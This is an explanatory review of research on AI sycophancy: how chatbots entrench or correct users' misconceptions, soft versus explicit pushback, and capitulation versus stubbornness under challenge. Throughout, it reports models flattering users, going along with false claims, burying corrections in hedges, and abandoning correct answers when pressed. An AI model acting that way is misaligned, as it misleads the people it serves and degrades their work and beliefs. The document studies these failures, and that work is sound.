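A tenth of people who did something unrelated also moved 5 points, so some of what counts as entrenchment is just inconsistency in how people use the scale. The neutral discussion still produced significantly more entrenchment than the unrelated activity, even when Ross and colleagues raised the threshold to 20 points. It did not significantly change the average, so other people must have moved towards the truth, and reporting only the average would have made the discussion look harmless.

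The 49-point figure is probably too high. The researchers excluded 41 people from the group that talked to the correcting chatbot because they had sent fewer than three relevant messages, but did not apply this filter to the other groups. Those 41 may have been the least interested or the least persuaded. If none of them had changed their beliefs, the effect would be about 38 points, which is still large.

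Ross and colleagues conclude that a chatbot needs "corrective intent", which seems to contradict the finding in *Just the facts* that facts work without any attempt to persuade. But their two chatbots differed in more than intent. The correcting chatbot's instructions included reasoning from finance professors. The neutral chatbot's instructions lacked this material and told it not to change people's minds in any direction. They report that only the correcting chatbot held a conversation of several turns. The neutral chatbot may therefore have failed because it supplied too few facts, and a chatbot that explained the facts without arguing might have done much better.

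GPT-4o may have made the same mistakes as some of the participants it talked to. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked it to rate the statements, its answers varied, and its average ratings indicated agreement with several of the misconceptions.

Asking learners to explain their thinking is a common teaching technique that can reveal a misconception, but it seems to have strengthened the misconception in some of the people who only wrote out their reasons. Those who then heard the case against their belief had also explained their reasons, yet they were no more likely to become entrenched than people who did the unrelated task. An assistant that asks the teacher why distance would cause the seasons should therefore address the reason the teacher gives.

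The evidence on how long these changes last comes from an earlier experiment by the same researchers. The correcting chatbot in that experiment reduced belief in misconceptions by about 30 points more than belief in neutral statements, such as that cats are better pets than dogs. The correction was still present 10 days later, but only 114 of the 278 people contacted came back. The researchers did not follow up with participants in the four-way comparison, so nobody knows whether the entrenchment lasted.

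### Explanations pitched too low

Ross and colleagues also varied how advanced the correcting chatbot's language was. Belief in the misconception fell by 54 points when the language matched people's own rating of their financial knowledge, but by only 26 when it was too simple. People also found the chatbot less convincing and less competent when its language was too simple. Explanations that were too advanced worked about as well as matched ones.

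The groups may not have been comparable. The researchers required a gap of at least three levels between the person and the chatbot on a seven-level scale, so only people with at least average knowledge could get an explanation that far below their own level. In the earlier experiment, people with above-average knowledge changed their beliefs about 23 points less than people with below-average knowledge, regardless of the explanation's level. This difference could account for much of the apparent effect of simple language. The researchers also kept only 44 per cent of the people in the matched group, but 80 per cent of those who got simple explanations, mostly because of the same filter for relevant messages.

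It still seems sensible not to talk down to people. The teacher may want a lesson that eight-year-olds can follow, but an assistant that explains the tilt to the teacher at that level could seem to know less than the teacher.

### Novices with an agreeable helper

People often bring misconceptions to a chatbot while trying to get something else done. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to fix each of two faulty prediction programs, with help from a different chatbot each time. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but one was instructed to be sycophantic.

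Before and after each task, the students rated 12 statements about the program on a scale that recorded what they believed and how sure they were. Their wrong beliefs improved significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the sycophantic one. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the main benefit was that students' confidence better matched the truth.

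The difference in their work was larger. The students achieved on average 49 per cent of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the less sycophantic chatbot, and 5 per cent with the sycophantic one. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a mistaken question, got irrelevant code in reply, and spent several turns trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

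The study had only 24 students, so the size of these effects is uncertain, and the researchers had designed one of the chatbots to mislead. But 17 of the students did not notice any difference in how agreeable the two chatbots were, and students rated them as similarly helpful and reliable. Some blamed their own questions for the sycophantic chatbot's poor advice. Direct correction did not always work either. One student ignored the less sycophantic chatbot's accurate warning about the program and later judged that chatbot unreliable because it had given the warning.

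### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can strengthen a misconception without endorsing it or saying anything false. Suppose the teacher asks for examples of cities where summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. An assistant could truthfully list Sydney, Cape Town and Buenos Aires, and each example would make the teacher surer of the distance theory. The assistant could expose the problem by adding that London has winter at that time.

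Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically why this misleads even a perfectly rational person. Let *h* be a possible explanation and *d*₀ what the person has already seen. When new evidence *d*₁ arrives, Bayes' rule says that the person should update like this:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum in the denominator covers every explanation *h*′ that the person is considering. If the evidence is a fair sample of the world, repeated updating leads to the explanation that best fits the world. But suppose the person states a favourite explanation, *h*\*, and the chatbot picks examples that *h*\* would predict. The person doesn't know how the examples were chosen and treats them as a fair sample.

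To see what happens on average, assume that people state each explanation as often as they believe it. The chance that the chatbot then produces *d*₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀), which equals the denominator in Bayes' rule. Averaging the updated beliefs over all possible examples makes the two cancel:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

On average, then, the conversation brings people's beliefs no closer to the truth, but each person becomes more confident in whichever explanation they happened to state. For example, suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and is evenly split between two rules, "the numbers go up by two" and "all the numbers are even". They guess the first rule, and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. If that sequence is ten times as likely under the first rule, because fewer sequences fit it, their confidence in that rule rises from 50 to 91 per cent. A second such sequence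 raises it to 99 per cent, even if the true rule is that all the numbers are even.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and the same puzzle, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed a rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and got another sequence from GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the model chose the sequences.

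| How GPT-5.1 chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without instructions on how to choose sequences, the model behaved much as it did when the researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often. In another group, the model praised people enthusiastically and 11.8 per cent found the rule, so praise does not seem to have been the main problem.

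The researchers had predicted that contradicting people's guesses would work better than confirming them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison between random sequences and the default model was much stronger, but exploratory. Random sequences were also harder on people. About 16 per cent of those who got them never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the model confirmed.

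Batista and Griffiths point out that the model could have taken a stated guess as a request for examples that fit, or continued an obvious pattern, so its replies may not have been sycophantic. A number puzzle also has much lower stakes than a belief someone has taught for twenty years. But every sequence that confirmed a guess could also satisfy the true rule, so checking the model's statements for accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

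### An assistant with no instruction to correct anyone

In the successful experiments, before the conversation began, researchers had used a survey to identify the false belief and named it in the model's instructions, and the person had agreed to discuss it. But when the teacher asks for a lesson plan, the assistant has to notice the distance theory on its own, recognise that it is false and decide to bring it up, though the teacher has not agreed to discuss it.

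In the study by Bo and colleagues, the less sycophantic chatbot had no instructions to correct students' misconceptions, but it usually did so when given a list of them. A separate model, which had the solutions to the task, made the list after reading each message. This suggests that the main difficulty in correcting a misconception may be noticing it, although calling a belief a misconception is a strong hint to correct it. The result also fits the idea that assistants often go along with false beliefs because they accept what users take for granted, so checking a request for false assumptions before answering could help.

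If *Just the facts* is right, an assistant that has noticed the error may not need to persuade anyone. It could tell the teacher that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January, explain the tilt and leave the teacher to judge. That would also avoid some of the ethical objections to machines that try to change people's minds. Telling an assistant to stay neutral about factual errors looks riskier, because Ross and colleagues gave a similar instruction to the chatbot that left more people entrenched.

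In the most common situation, an ordinary assistant encounters a misconception that nobody has pointed out to it. No experiment here tested this and then checked the user's belief weeks later. The figures from Ross and colleagues give a rough idea of what could happen. Suppose an assistant argued against a third of its users' misconceptions and discussed the rest neutrally. Average belief in the misconceptions would fall by about 15 points, which would look like a success even though about a fifth of the users would end up more convinced of their mistake.

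## Corrections that users do not notice

A teacher may miss an assistant's correction of the distance theory if it is one soft phrase in forty lines of activities and quiz questions, even though someone checking the reply for accuracy will find it.

### Four kinds of phrase

*Pushback in a Haystack* sorts the phrases models use to respond to a user's claim into four kinds. The table gives an invented example of each, in response to the belief that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun.

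| Kind of phrase | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | Calls the claim false or in need of correction | "That explanation of summer is false." |
| Indirect pushback | Casts doubt through hedges, qualifications or alternatives | "The distance account is something of a simplification." |
| Praise | Compliments the claim | "That's an insightful link between orbits and weather." |
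| Confirmation | Treats the claim as true, at least partly or in some contexts | "You're right that distance affects how much sunlight we get." |

The confirmation is accurate but incomplete, and a teacher who believes the distance theory will probably take it as agreement with the whole theory.

A reply can contain several of these kinds at once. An assistant might send the teacher this:

> What a great theme for a lesson! Linking summer to the Earth's orbit gives pupils something they can picture. They can start by walking an oval round a lamp and calling out "summer" at the nearest point, then draw the orbit and label the four seasons. For older pupils, you could mention that the distance explanation is something of a simplification and that the tilt of the Earth's axis also plays a part. You can finish with a five-question quiz on the diagram.

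Many studies of sycophancy label each reply as either pushing back or going along with the user. This reply could easily count as pushing back, because it calls the distance account a simplification and mentions the tilt. But even a teacher who reads every line will learn only that the tilt "also plays a part", and will still have pupils call out "summer" at the point the Earth passes in January.

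### What models write when someone wants study help

To measure how common such replies are, the researchers took 179 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba) and completed them with their wrong answers, producing 2,685 false statements. They gave these statements to seven models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller open models, in three kinds of request. In the first, the user asked whether the statement was true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or resources related to it, and in the third, a professor asked for academic papers about it. Some of the student and professor requests also named a source for the statement, such as a textbook or a friend.

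When students and professors asked for help, the models pushed back in 65.3 per cent of their replies. They mixed pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4 per cent of all replies, or 45 per cent of those that pushed back. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed the two most often, in 60.1 per cent of its replies. Most models tended to affirm before pushing back, so a reader who stopped early would see only the affirmation. Usually, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back contained an explicit refutation.

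Most of the models pushed back more when someone asked directly whether the statement was true, so they often had the knowledge but did not use it. They pushed back less when the statement came from a textbook than when it came from a friend, and they tended to explicitly refute professors less often than students. A teacher who mentions the diagram in the school textbook may therefore get a softer correction than a pupil would.

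In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the replies that pushed back did so only indirectly. This fits the common view that speakers of these languages communicate less directly than speakers of English or German. But local norms don't fully explain how the models replied, since five of the seven praised users most in Hindi, while research on South Asian families describes praise there as restrained.

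These figures have two weaknesses. First, the researchers counted only phrases that comment on the user's claim, because their annotators could not reliably judge the technical content. A reply that explained the tilt correctly but never related it to the distance theory would count as having no pushback, so some of the remaining third of replies may have contained the right information. Second, the researchers labeled the phrases with a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was least reliable on indirect pushback. Its agreement with human annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.55 to 0.69 for indirect pushback and from 0.75 to 0.86 for explicit refutation.

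Other research confirms that models often let an error pass when the user wants something done. In *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected a false date when asked about it on its own, but accepted the same date inside a task and wrote the requested text. Qwen 3.5 9B accepted 54.2 per cent of false dates and 43.9 per cent of false claims about causes, the category that includes the distance theory. Yet it was among the models that pushed back most consistently in *Pushback in a Haystack*. The two studies used different falsehoods, but the kind of request may also matter. A model asked for reading on a topic is free to comment on the topic, whereas a request for a finished lesson requires text that depends on the error.

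### What readers took from the replies

The researchers then tested whether people notice pushback, using 300 paid online participants, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. Each participant saw five false statements on difficult exam topics. They rated each statement's accuracy on a five-point scale, read a model's reply to a student who had asked for study resources, and rated the statement again. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers told participants that they were judging the suggested search terms and had them copy out the best three.

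Each participant saw only one kind of reply: explicit refutation without affirmation, indirect pushback without affirmation, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief in the false statements. The table shows how often they rated a statement somewhat or very inaccurate at the end.

| Reply | English speakers | German speakers |
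|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| Indirect pushback only | 28.7% | 28.6% |

These percentages include people who had doubted the statement from the start, so even fewer changed their minds because of the reply. The study's title suggests that readers may have missed the pushback, which took up only two or three of the roughly 47 lines in an average reply to students and professors. However, the researchers had chosen replies for the experiment in which the refutation began in the first fifth of the text.

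Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, the only replies that significantly lowered belief in the statement were those that affirmed it and then pushed back indirectly. Chinese speakers may be better at recognising indirect criticism, but the experiment cannot establish this because the researchers chose the five statements separately for each language and the Chinese speakers had more education on average. Each combination of language and reply type also had only about 25 people, whose responses varied widely.

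Directness may not explain all of the advantage of explicit refutation. Replies in the explicit group contained several explicit phrases and sometimes indirect ones too, while replies in the indirect group had pushback in at most two lines, so repetition could explain part of the difference. The replies were also actual model outputs, so they may have differed in how well they explained the topic.

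Like the teacher, the participants were reading the reply for something other than a correction. But they had not spent years relying on the false statements, and most had probably never thought about them. They were also used to online studies, which reward people for paying attention, so real students might miss more. A student with an exam next week has more reason to care whether the statement is true, though.

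### Why polite corrections are easy to miss

People also turn to politeness when they have to point out a mistake, and more so when the subject is sensitive, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Perils of Polite Misunderstandings*. The article summarises *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, a review by Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys, which found that politeness takes mental effort to interpret and creates confusion about what the speaker means. This confusion can be useful when little is at stake, but dangerous when a crew is handling an emergency on a plane or a patient is choosing a treatment. An assistant that softens its corrections could therefore do much more harm when someone asks about medicine than when someone asks about the seasons.

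People who give criticism often don't realise how unclear it is. In six studies with 1,883 people, Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018, *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals*) found that managers overestimate how accurately employees understand negative feedback, partly because managers express it indirectly. One of these studies, which Schaerer and Swaab (2019) describe for a general audience in *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?*, covered 566 employees and their 173 managers at a non-profit organisation. The employees thought their feedback was more positive than the managers expected them to, and the gap widened as the feedback got worse.

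People who test AI models may make the same mistake as the managers. A tester who knows that the distance theory is false will recognise "something of a simplification" as a correction, whereas the teacher could take it to mean that the theory is true but leaves out detail. A better test would give the reply to someone who doesn't know the answer and then ask them what causes the seasons.

The gap disappeared when the researchers warned managers that employees were unlikely to see the evaluation the way the managers did. Managers were also clearer when employees asked them to be as accurate as possible. A teacher could end the request with "Tell me plainly if anything I've said is wrong", though these experiments involved people, and a model may respond differently.

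### Hedges that do no harm

Hedging does not always weaken a correction. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, showed people news headlines as if on social media until they chose to share a false one. The 1,589 people who did so then received a comment on their post saying either that the article was "definitely not true" or that it "might not be true". People found the hedged comments more polite and less aggressive, but the two versions changed their beliefs by about the same amount.

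In both versions, though, the comment also cited the fact-checking site Snopes, which had either called the headline false or traced it to a website that makes up stories. Even when the commenter sounded unsure, the comment therefore included a firm judgment from Snopes. In the indirect replies from *Pushback in a Haystack*, nobody stated plainly that the claim was false. This may explain why hedging seemed harmless in only one of the studies, although a two-sentence comment is also much harder to misread than 47 lines of study advice. Martel and colleagues warn that their estimates are imprecise and don't prove that hedging has no effect.

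An experiment on tone supports the same conclusion. Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed with a false claim that pasteurising milk destroys its nutrients. Some people also saw two replies correcting it, which gave the same facts in a neutral, sympathetic ("I know it can be super confusing, but this isn't true") or insulting tone. All three tones reduced belief in the claim equally well. People who saw the insulting replies also found the original post less civil, though its wording was the same for everyone.

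The study covers only one topic, and its participants watched someone else get corrected. People who are corrected themselves may care more about tone. But the sympathetic reply combined kindness with an explicit refutation, a combination missing from the experiment with 300 people. Such replies were considered for that experiment, but models wrote them too rarely to provide enough examples.

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson distinguished positive politeness, which affirms the listener through compliments or interest, from negative politeness, which avoids imposing on the listener through hedges and indirect wording. Models seem to prefer negative politeness. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that they rely heavily on it even in situations where people prefer to build rapport. Negative politeness is riskier in a correction because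 hedges change how sure the claim sounds, while taking an interest in the teacher's class does not.

### Praise before and after criticism

Managers and teachers often learn to put criticism between two compliments, which is called the feedback sandwich. Some models structure their replies the same way. Nobody has yet shown how well this works when a chatbot does it, and the results for human feedback are mixed. Parkes and others found that sandwiches "affect perceptions but not performance", as the title of their 2013 paper puts it. In *The use of feedback in teaching undergraduate dental students*, 69 students rated sandwiches about as highly as a method in which the teacher asks for the student's view, gives feedback and then asks again. The average ratings were 24.7 and 23.2 out of 26, but they measured what students thought of the feedback, not what they learned from it.

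In *Comparison of the effects of apprenticeship training by sandwich feedback*, trainee operating-room staff in Iran who received sandwich feedback, which places criticism between praise, became more competent than trainees taught in the usual way. But the usual training included no specific or structured feedback, so the benefit may have come from the criticism rather than the praise around it.

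Praise can also suggest low expectations. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier laboratory work in which praising African American students before criticising their essays did not improve their response to the criticism. It helped to explain that the critic had high standards and believed the student could meet them. In the paper's own experiments, seventh-graders who received this message with their teacher's criticism were more likely to revise their essays, and in a second experiment they wrote better final drafts. The effects were generally larger for African American students, especially those who mistrusted their school.

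These experiments measured motivation and essay quality, so they provide little evidence on whether anyone gives up a false belief. But they show that a teacher can encourage a student without softening the criticism. Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, note that some teachers tone down or withhold criticism to protect students, and argue that this deprives students of a chance to learn. An adult asking for a lesson plan might find it patronising to hear that a chatbot believes in them. The chatbot could convey much the same respect by saying that the explanation is worth getting right because a class will rely on it.

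*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models praise users more than the quality of their writing warrants. On moral reasoning tasks, the rate was 53.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Excessive praise was concentrated in tasks that involve interpreting social situations, so it may be less common in replies about astronomy.

Developers might be able to reduce agreement with false claims without making a model colder. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise correspond to different directions in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They could strengthen or weaken either behaviour without affecting the other by adding or subtracting its direction. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, but Vennemeyer and colleagues'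 result suggests that warmth and accuracy don't have to change together.

### Starting the reply with "Wait a minute"

*Pushback in a Haystack* also tests a simple remedy borrowed from Myra Cheng and colleagues, which is to begin the model's reply with "Wait a minute" and let the model write the rest. People often use "wait" just before they correct something, so a model that continues from it is more likely to write a correction. The models' written reasoning fits this idea. More than 95 per cent of the reasoning traces from the two Qwen models, which pushed back most consistently, contained "wait", compared with 17.6 per cent for Mistral Small 4 and 2.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

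Tests of the phrase covered 500 requests per model and language, in English and in translation. The phrase could increase pushback against false statements, and some models replying in English pushed back as often as when asked directly whether the statement was true. It also reduced praise and hedging, though not always completely. But some of the increase in pushback came with objections to true statements.

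False positives matter because most of what people tell an assistant is probably true. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests contain a false claim. If the phrase raised the rate of pushback on false claims from 65 to 85 per cent, the assistant would correct 10 more of them. If it also raised the rate on true claims from 2 to 6 per cent, the assistant would wrongly object to 38 more of those. A teacher who correctly asked for a lesson on the Earth's tilt might then have to defend the request. It would be safer to use the phrase to make the model check the claim before replying, and object only if it finds an error.

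### A warm reply that is hard to misread

An assistant can be kind to the teacher by acknowledging that the mistake is common, taking an interest in the class and doing the work the teacher asked for. None of this requires calling the distance theory "a simplification" or "partly right". The same applies to a student who begs a tutor not to say they are wrong. The tutor can reassure the student about making mistakes, but not about the answer. For the teacher, the assistant might write:

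> Since your class will be relying on this explanation, I want to correct the idea that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. It's false, though it's a very common mistake that plenty of Harvard graduates have made too. The Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. Summer comes from the tilt of the Earth's axis. In June the tilt puts the midday Sun higher in the northern sky, so its light falls more steeply, and it also makes the days longer. I've built the lesson around that. It starts with you asking your pupils why summer is hot. If anyone says that we're nearer the Sun, you can ask what the weather is like in Australia at Christmas. The pupils then shine a torch straight down on a sheet of paper, tilt the paper, and compare the two patches of light.

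The reply contains the usual parts of a refutation, and the teacher reads that the idea is false before reaching any activities. The wording is sympathetic to people who make the mistake, but it doesn't suggest that the distance theory is partly right. Nobody has tested whether such a reply works better than a blunt one in a long chatbot answer, but the experiment on milk gives some reason to expect that the sympathetic wording would do no harm.

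The teacher may still skip straight to the activities. In this version, the activities depend on Earth's tilt, so the pupils would get a sound lesson and the teacher might notice that something had changed. The assistant could also follow Schaerer and Swaab's advice to managers to have the listener put the message in their own words. For example, it might ask how the teacher would explain to a pupil why London is cold in January, when the Earth is nearest the Sun.

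## Standing firm without becoming stubborn

An assistant can also fail by refusing to revise an answer when the user is right or has good evidence. Suppose it tells a teacher in Sydney that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in summer, and the teacher points out that this happens in July, which is winter in Sydney. If the assistant repeats its answer, it is still wrong. Murray, Qi and colleagues describe a stranger case in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026). When a user asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

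Training models to reject falsehoods can also make them reject true claims. The training data for Tülu 3, an open model, included about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and answers denying that he did. The finished model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. Murray and colleagues found that adding examples of true inventions made models reject fewer true claims while still rejecting more than 90 per cent of the false ones.

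### Four outcomes of a disagreement

When a user objects to an answer, the user may be right or wrong, and the model may keep its answer or change it.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong | Firmness: it still says the tilt causes the seasons | Capitulation: it now says distance causes them |
| User is right | Stubbornness: it repeats that the Earth is farthest away in Sydney's summer | Correction: it accepts that the Earth is nearest then |

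Measuring only one of these outcomes can mislead. EDUFRAMETRAP's two tutors gave way in about 14 per cent of dialogues, but its students were always wrong, so the result doesn't show how often the tutors would have accepted a valid correction. The benchmark that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used contains no valid user claims, so it cannot measure how often an assistant wrongly contradicts someone.

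Counting every change of answer as a failure is no better, because some changes are correct. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) applied the scoring of an existing test, SYCON Bench, to 55 conversations in which the user presents valid new evidence partway through. The scoring recorded a change of side in 25 of them, but the paper's own automated judge rated the model's behavior as correct in 14 of those 25.

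Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, reports both capitulation and correction. Lee had small open models answer multiple-choice questions, challenged them with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and had them write a reply before answering again. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B as Lee varied the maximum length of the reply, measured in tokens (fragments of words).

| Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
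|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points (not significant) |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

A test that counted only abandoned answers would conclude that longer replies made the model worse. But let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of those that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

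(1 − a)c − ak

An objection therefore helps when *a* is below c/(c + k), which is 76 per cent for the longer replies. Qwen3-4B started below that, at 66 per cent. If it started at 95 per cent on another topic and the two rates stayed the same, it would lose almost 11 points. A model would probably abandon correct answers less often on facts it knows well, such as the cause of the seasons, but a bare objection could also do little to improve its accuracy there.

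The challenge may not have caused the improvement. Qwen3-4B gave its first answer as a single letter with no reasoning, and Lee did not test how it would answer if it had the same room to reason but was not challenged.

Smaller models gain less from changing their answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir, 2026), unsupported pushback made two models abandon 42 to 43 per cent of their right answers and correct about 13 per cent of their wrong ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the ratio of harmful changes to helpful ones fell from 5.0 in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 0.7 in one with 14 billion.

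The two-by-two table sorts outcomes by who is right, which the model doesn't know when it answers. If a user is right but gives no reason, a model that keeps a well-supported answer isn't being unreasonable. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 per cent of the correct answers that users suggested. These low rates may not show stubbornness, because the users had added "I am not sure". A fairer test would have users present evidence along with the right answer.

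### Whether models defer to the user or to any claim

Sycophancy and useful correction may be hard to separate because they come from the same process. Shapira and colleagues call this process in-context updating, which means revising an answer in response to information in the conversation. In their account, a sycophantic model gives the user's claim too much weight as evidence, whereas the usual explanation is that the model seeks the user's approval.

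Researchers gave hard multiple-choice questions to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They then took the questions each model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. They varied the source of this claim among the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources and a lookup tool.

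All of these sources drew models towards the wrong answer, and the credible ones did so far more often than the user. Models also followed a source more often as the prompt raised its stated accuracy from 20 to 50 to 90 per cent. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. However, models followed a user's bare claim more often than a friend's.

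The researchers also tested whether models answer differently when told that the user, rather than only a private grader, will see the answer. In both cases, they told the models that the score depended only on being correct. The user's false claim had about the same effect either way. The models had not ignored the instructions, since they could say who would see the answer and used this information in a side task where it affected how many points they could earn.

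If models weigh all claims in a similar way, a model that resists users' claims may also resist claims from better sources. To check this, the researchers added questions that the models had got wrong, making up half of the total, and paired each with a suggestion of the right answer. The table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggestion.

| Who makes the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
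|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A credible source | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 would score much better than Sonnet 5 on a test that measured only sycophancy. But if half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 accepted at most 54 per cent of the correct ones from credible sources, even if it rejected every wrong one. It was only 6 percentage points more likely to follow a credible source than a user, which suggests general resistance to changing its answers more than good judgement of evidence. Under the same assumption, Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96 per cent of the credible sources' wrong suggestions. Such deference may be reasonable when a source is reliable, but the models had only the prompt's description to go on.

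Telling models to be less agreeable had a similar side effect. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to follow credible sources. The drop in agreement with users was closely correlated with the drop in following sources, at 0.87 for the four leading models.

### Removing a thousand weights

These correlations don't show that the same parts of a model produce both behaviours. To find out, Shapira and colleagues experimented on the weights of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. For each model, the researchers collected 512 examples in which it had given way to a user, and estimated how setting each weight to zero would affect those replies:

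estimated change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here *w* is the weight and ℓ is the loss, which is higher when the model gives the reply a lower probability. A large positive result means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic reply less likely. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million.

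Removing the chosen weights reduced how often the models gave way when users challenged a correct answer, from 84.7 to 48.6 per cent of the time for Llama and from 38.1 to 14.8 per cent for Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size made almost no difference. Both models largely kept their general abilities but became less responsive to credible sources, even when the source was correcting an error. None of the examples used to choose the weights had involved such sources.

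The researchers then chose 1,000 weights again, this time using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. Of these weights, 39 per cent in Llama and 30 per cent in Qwen were the same as before. For comparison, repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 85 per cent in Llama and 70 per cent in Qwen, while a selection based on recalling facts overlapped by about 1 per cent.

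This is good evidence that a model can be sycophantic without working out what would please the reader. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that training on human approval makes models sycophantic. Training on ratings could lead a model to give users' claims extra weight, even when only a grader will see the answer. The model could also use much the same parameters to process users' claims as it uses for claims from other sources. If this had happened, we would expect a user's claim to influence the model more than a friend's, as it does. Shapira and colleagues present their account as a refinement of earlier work on preference training.

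More than 60 per cent of the selected weights were not shared, so part of the mechanism may be specific to users. Removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise or validation of users' moral views. The wish for approval, or training that imitates it, may explain those behaviours better than it explains agreement about facts.

### Whether resisting pressure has to cost openness

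In the experiments on the four leading models, the models were instructed to return only the letter of an option. More room to reason may weaken the link between correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. Lee trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell which wrong answers a model would correct after a challenge. Lee then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. The probe improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone when replies were cut short, but not when the model could write up to 1,024 tokens. Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, so Opus 5 may behave differently.

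Training models against sycophancy often makes them less open to evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to pressure 33 points less often, but it also accepted good evidence 49 to 54 points less often. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept good evidence improved both abilities in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, so the trade-off can be avoided.

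A test that measures only agreement with false statements can miss a drop in agreement with true ones. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), Llama-3-8B passed the usual test after its activations were adjusted to make it less sycophantic. The adjustment also made the model agree less with true statements, though it reduced sycophantic agreement much more.

Results for newer models are more encouraging. Pulipaka and colleagues ran ten-message conversations with eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, and their judge never recorded a failure to update on good evidence, with or without the instruction. But the lack of recorded failures may reflect the test as much as the models. When the researchers looked closely at GPT-5.6 Luna's answers in the scenarios designed to test updating, they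 found that its first answer was often already right, so it had nothing to revise.

### When an assistant should correct someone

So far the user has objected to something the assistant said. When the user's own message contains the error, the assistant has to decide whether to raise it at all. The case for doing so can be set out in steps:

1. The assistant has good grounds for thinking that the user's claim is false.
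2. The error matters to what the user is trying to do.
3. Correcting it respects the user, because it gives them reasons and leaves the decision to them.
4. So the assistant should correct the error.

All three premises hold for the lesson on why summer is hot. The evidence against the distance theory is overwhelming, and a class will learn whatever the lesson teaches. The teacher asked only for a lesson plan, but presumably wants a correct one. A student in the study by Bo and colleagues similarly said that the sycophantic chatbot did what "you say you want" while the other worked out "what you actually want". The premises are less certain in other cases.

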